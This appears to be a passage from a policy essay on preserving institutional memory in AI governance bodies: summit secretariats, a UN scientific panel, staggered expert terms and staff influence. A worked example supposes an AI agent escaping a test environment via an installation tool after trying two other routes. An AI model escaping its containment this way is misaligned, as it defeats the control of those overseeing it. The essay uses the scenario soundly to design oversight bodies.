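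The AI summits have the opposite problem, because each host starts almost from nothing. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed keeping a small team from one summit to the next and adding staff appointed by each host. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a troika. Regions would take turns, and countries within a region would bid to host, with the host chosen two years ahead. A committee of leading AI countries would maintain a multi-year plan, and officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises.

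This would have filled the gap after Seoul, when no one was responsible for checking whether companies had kept their safety commitments. A troika alone might not have been enough, because with a summit every year, each host would leave it after about three years, while some of the companies' promises have no end date. The standing team could keep the list of promises as hosts change.

Velasco and colleagues rejected both leaving everything to the summit host and creating a fully independent secretariat. Relying on the host is cheap and flexible, but record-keeping suffers. An independent secretariat would provide the most continuity, but it would need a budget and a treaty or similar agreement, and governments might distrust whichever organisation housed it. The OECD is an obvious candidate, but China is not a member. Velasco and colleagues also thought that heads of government gave the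 early summits their attention partly because hosts could shape them to suit themselves, so a strong secretariat could make hosting less attractive.

The compromise also has weak points. The shared agenda is modelled on the EU's presidency trios, whose programmes tend to be out of date by the third presidency. The memo warns that larger countries could dominate a group of three cooperating hosts. It also proposes including leading AI companies, perhaps as observers, in the discussions on advanced AI, which would bring in technical expertise from organisations the summits are meant to influence. Two of the memo's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind, though the memo notes that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

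The memo favours neutral venues but would let only the leading AI countries host, and its provisional list of 16 leaves out Switzerland, the 2027 host.

Governments have adopted part of the idea but not the plan, because agreeing on a date and a city is easier than paying for staff they do not control. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit with Switzerland in 2027 and host the next one in 2028, according to SceneNow's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026). The announcement came in February 2026, so the Emirates have about two years to prepare. But Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) find in a follow-up memo that the series still has an improvised secretariat and that hosts still drive the agenda.

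### Two levels for the UN panel

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), an Oxford plan, would have separated the rotating governments from the experts who do the science. The 40 states on the council serve three-year terms and meet three times a year, while the experts who draft the report serve renewable two-year terms and meet monthly. Four working groups, each the same size as the drafting committee (15 to 20 experts), meet every two weeks, bringing the total to 75 to 100 experts.

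The most useful idea for preserving memory is in the working groups, each of which has an expert from the main committee as chair and an institution as vice-chair. Morse and colleagues expected some experts to leave early because of the workload, so they wanted an organisation alongside the experts that would learn from one report to the next. They suggested the British institute for the group on capabilities and risks, since it had already supported the first International AI Safety Report. The UN's telecommunications, education and development agencies could have supported the other groups.

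However, the plan excludes current government employees from the expert committee but has a government institute lead its most sensitive working group. The institute's staff would know how the last report settled each dispute, while the chair might be in their first year. The plan also calls for a norm that leading AI countries always sit on the council, which would in effect make them permanent members while the others rotate. The plan does not propose staggered terms for either level.

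Choosing an institution to hold the memory is difficult. Carnegie Endowment (2024) favoured two separate but coordinated reports and considered three hosts for the one on the risks of advanced AI. The network of institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council had less political baggage but weaker funding. An AI body that depends on such a host should keep its own copy of the records.

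The UN has since created a simpler arrangement in which a lasting body supports a rotating one. The Global Dialogue has new co-chairs for its second meeting, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the scientific panel's work to plan it. This will help until February 2029, when all the panel members' terms end.

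### A panel of 24

One expert panel could combine some of these ideas. Suppose it has 24 members with four-year terms, and six terms end every December. The appointing authority can renew a member once. New members attend its meetings for three months before their terms begin, as incoming members of the Security Council do. The panel has 20 permanent technical staff and must record its reasons for every decision.

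Four years is a reasonable term because it came close to the best result in the earlier illustration, whether AI knowledge went out of date quickly or slowly. A new panel would have to stagger its first members' terms. It could draw lots to give six of them one year, six two years, six three years and six the full four.

Renewing members reduces how many leave each year. If the authority renews nobody, all six members whose terms end that year leave. If it renews half of those who finish a first term, eventually four members finish a first term each December and two finish a second. Two of the four finishing a first term stay, so four people leave and four arrive. Sixteen members are then in their first term and eight in their second.

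Suppose that in June a company reports that an AI agent escaped from a test environment by using a software installation tool to reach the company's wider network. Three members and four staff examine whether the tool had a simple flaw or training had taught the model to look for ways around its limits. The evidence favours the flaw. The company repairs it and promises to repeat a particular test before every release. One member remains unconvinced because the agent had tried two other routes first.

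Three years later, an agent built by another company escapes in a similar way. The first company's repair is irrelevant to the new case, but the two failed attempts may be very important.

| Who or what could remember | At the first incident | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members, if nobody is renewed | 24 | 6 |
| Panel members, if half are renewed after a first term | 24 | 12 |
| At least one of the three members on the case, if nobody is renewed | Certain | 60% likely |
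| At least one of the three members on the case, if half are renewed | Certain | 89% likely |
| Technical staff, if 15% leave each year | 20 | About 12 |
| At least one of the four staff on the case, if 15% leave each year | Certain | 98% likely |
| Written reasons | Complete file | Complete file, if someone looks for it |

The figures for the three members assume that the panel chose them at random and that nobody resigned. If 30% of staff left each year, the chance that at least one of the four remained would drop to 81%. Even that may be too optimistic, because the staff figures assume that people leave independently, and a budget cut or a rival's recruitment drive could remove all four together.

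If all members served the same three-year term with no renewal, none would remember the case. The 24-seat panel has between six and twelve members who do. Under the EU panel's voting rules, eight members could demand information from the company and thirteen could issue a formal alert. Twelve members who remember the case could therefore demand information on their own but would need one more vote to issue an alert, while six would need other members' votes for either.

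But most of those witnesses know only what they heard in a meeting. If confidentiality rules restricted the file to three members, the others may never have learned about the failed attempts. The panel could improve the odds by always giving one of the three places to somebody in the first year of a term. That member would still be serving three years later unless they resigned, and could also learn from the two more experienced colleagues on the case.

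The three-month overlap also helps, by letting new members learn from those about to leave. The twelve members who arrived after the first incident came in groups of four a year, and each group had this overlap. Departing members are probably more likely to mention which company gives vague answers, or which member of staff knows the old cases, than to describe an old escape in detail without being prompted. The panel should therefore also be able to phone former members, and their duty of secrecy should include an exception for such calls.

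Besides the decision, the written file for this case should record the rejected explanation, the evidence against it, the dissenting member's reasons, the company's promise, and the kind of new evidence that would justify reopening the case. A note reading "cause: faulty installation tool; repaired" would make the next panel less likely to notice the connection. Staff should be required to search the old files whenever a new incident is reported.

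### How much of this design has been tested?

The numbers for staggered terms are arithmetic and hold as long as members serve out their terms. There is also some evidence that mixing long-serving and new members improves judgement, since a mix reduced the harm done by long tenure on the company boards studied. No study has compared how panels with different terms handle an AI incident or anything close to one.

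Renewing terms keeps more members who saw earlier decisions being made, but may make members less independent. The authority could limit this risk by applying published criteria and explaining each refusal. This would plausibly protect members, though the EPA's missing files show how easily an agency can neglect such a rule. A single eight-year term would remove the problem, but some poorly chosen members would stay for eight years, and members would lose touch with newer research.

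For the overlap, the Security Council's experience is encouraging, but nobody has measured the benefit.

The EU Council's long experience with its secretariat provides better evidence for keeping permanent staff. But it offers no comparison of the Council with and without that staff, so it cannot show how large the benefit is.

There is good evidence that missing records do damage, but much less evidence that good records can replace people. The climate panel manages with its public records, whereas a confidential dispute about why an AI agent tried three exits is harder to write down.

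### Does the power move to the staff?

The main objection to all these designs is that whoever stays will end up in charge. If each part-time member of the 24-seat panel gives two days a month, the panel supplies 576 working days a year, while 20 full-time staff supply about 4,400. The staff draft the options, choose which old cases to circulate and speak to the companies most often. They answer mainly to their managers, while members answer publicly for the panel's decisions.

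Term limits strengthened state agencies, but it is less clear that they strengthened the legislatures' own staff. This is somewhat reassuring for a panel with its own staff, but not for one like the EU panel, whose secretariat belongs to the body it advises.

The second escape shows how this could happen without bad intent. Staff who believed in the faulty tool three years ago might summarise the case as a simple repair. If all the panel's members had arrived since then, nobody on it could contradict them. On the 24-seat panel, the dissenting member might still be there, or another witness might remember the argument. Staggered terms therefore limit the staff's power as well as preserving memory. A body that relies on staff because all its members leave together is much more exposed to that power.

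Permanent members raise the same worry, but their influence is easier to measure because their votes can be counted. The seven Federal Reserve governors hold seven of the FOMC's twelve votes, enough to outvote all the regional presidents. The ECB's permanent voters hold six of 21 votes. An AI body with a permanent core would do better to copy the ECB's proportions.

One reply to the objection is to give staff long but fixed contracts, perhaps eight years with no renewal, so that nobody could control the files for a whole career. But the panel would lose some of the memory it hired them to keep. With steady recruitment and 15% leaving early each year, about nine of the 20 staff present at an incident would remain three years later, compared with twelve under open-ended contracts. The repeated exceptions to the chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit are another reason for caution,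 and there is no evidence that such limits reduce staff influence. It would probably be wiser to limit terms only for the top staff, who decide what members see, and let specialists stay.

There is more evidence on published records, and it is mixed. Since 1993, the FOMC has released full transcripts of its meetings after a five-year delay. Research that Ehrmann and colleagues cite found that publication made presidents without a vote more willing to voice disagreement and voting presidents less willing. If members of an AI panel reacted as the voting presidents did, a verbatim record would lack some of the objections they would otherwise have raised.

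A written statement of reasons avoids some of this. Members could speak freely in the meeting, then agree on the reasons for their decision and attach any dissent. The panel could publish the statement with company secrets removed and keep the full version for its successors. A member who distrusts a staff summary could compare it with what the earlier panel signed. Staff would probably still write the first draft, so the rapporteur and any dissenters should have to approve their own parts.

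Outside reviewers can check what neither staff nor members want to examine, as they did at the EPA and the chemical weapons inspectorate, but they have less power to make anyone act on their findings.

A small outside team could reopen ten of the 24-seat panel's closed cases every two years. The team should choose the cases itself, at random, and interview former members as well as current staff. In the case of the escaped agent, it would ask for the evidence of the two failed attempts and check whether staff mentioned those attempts in their summary for newer members.
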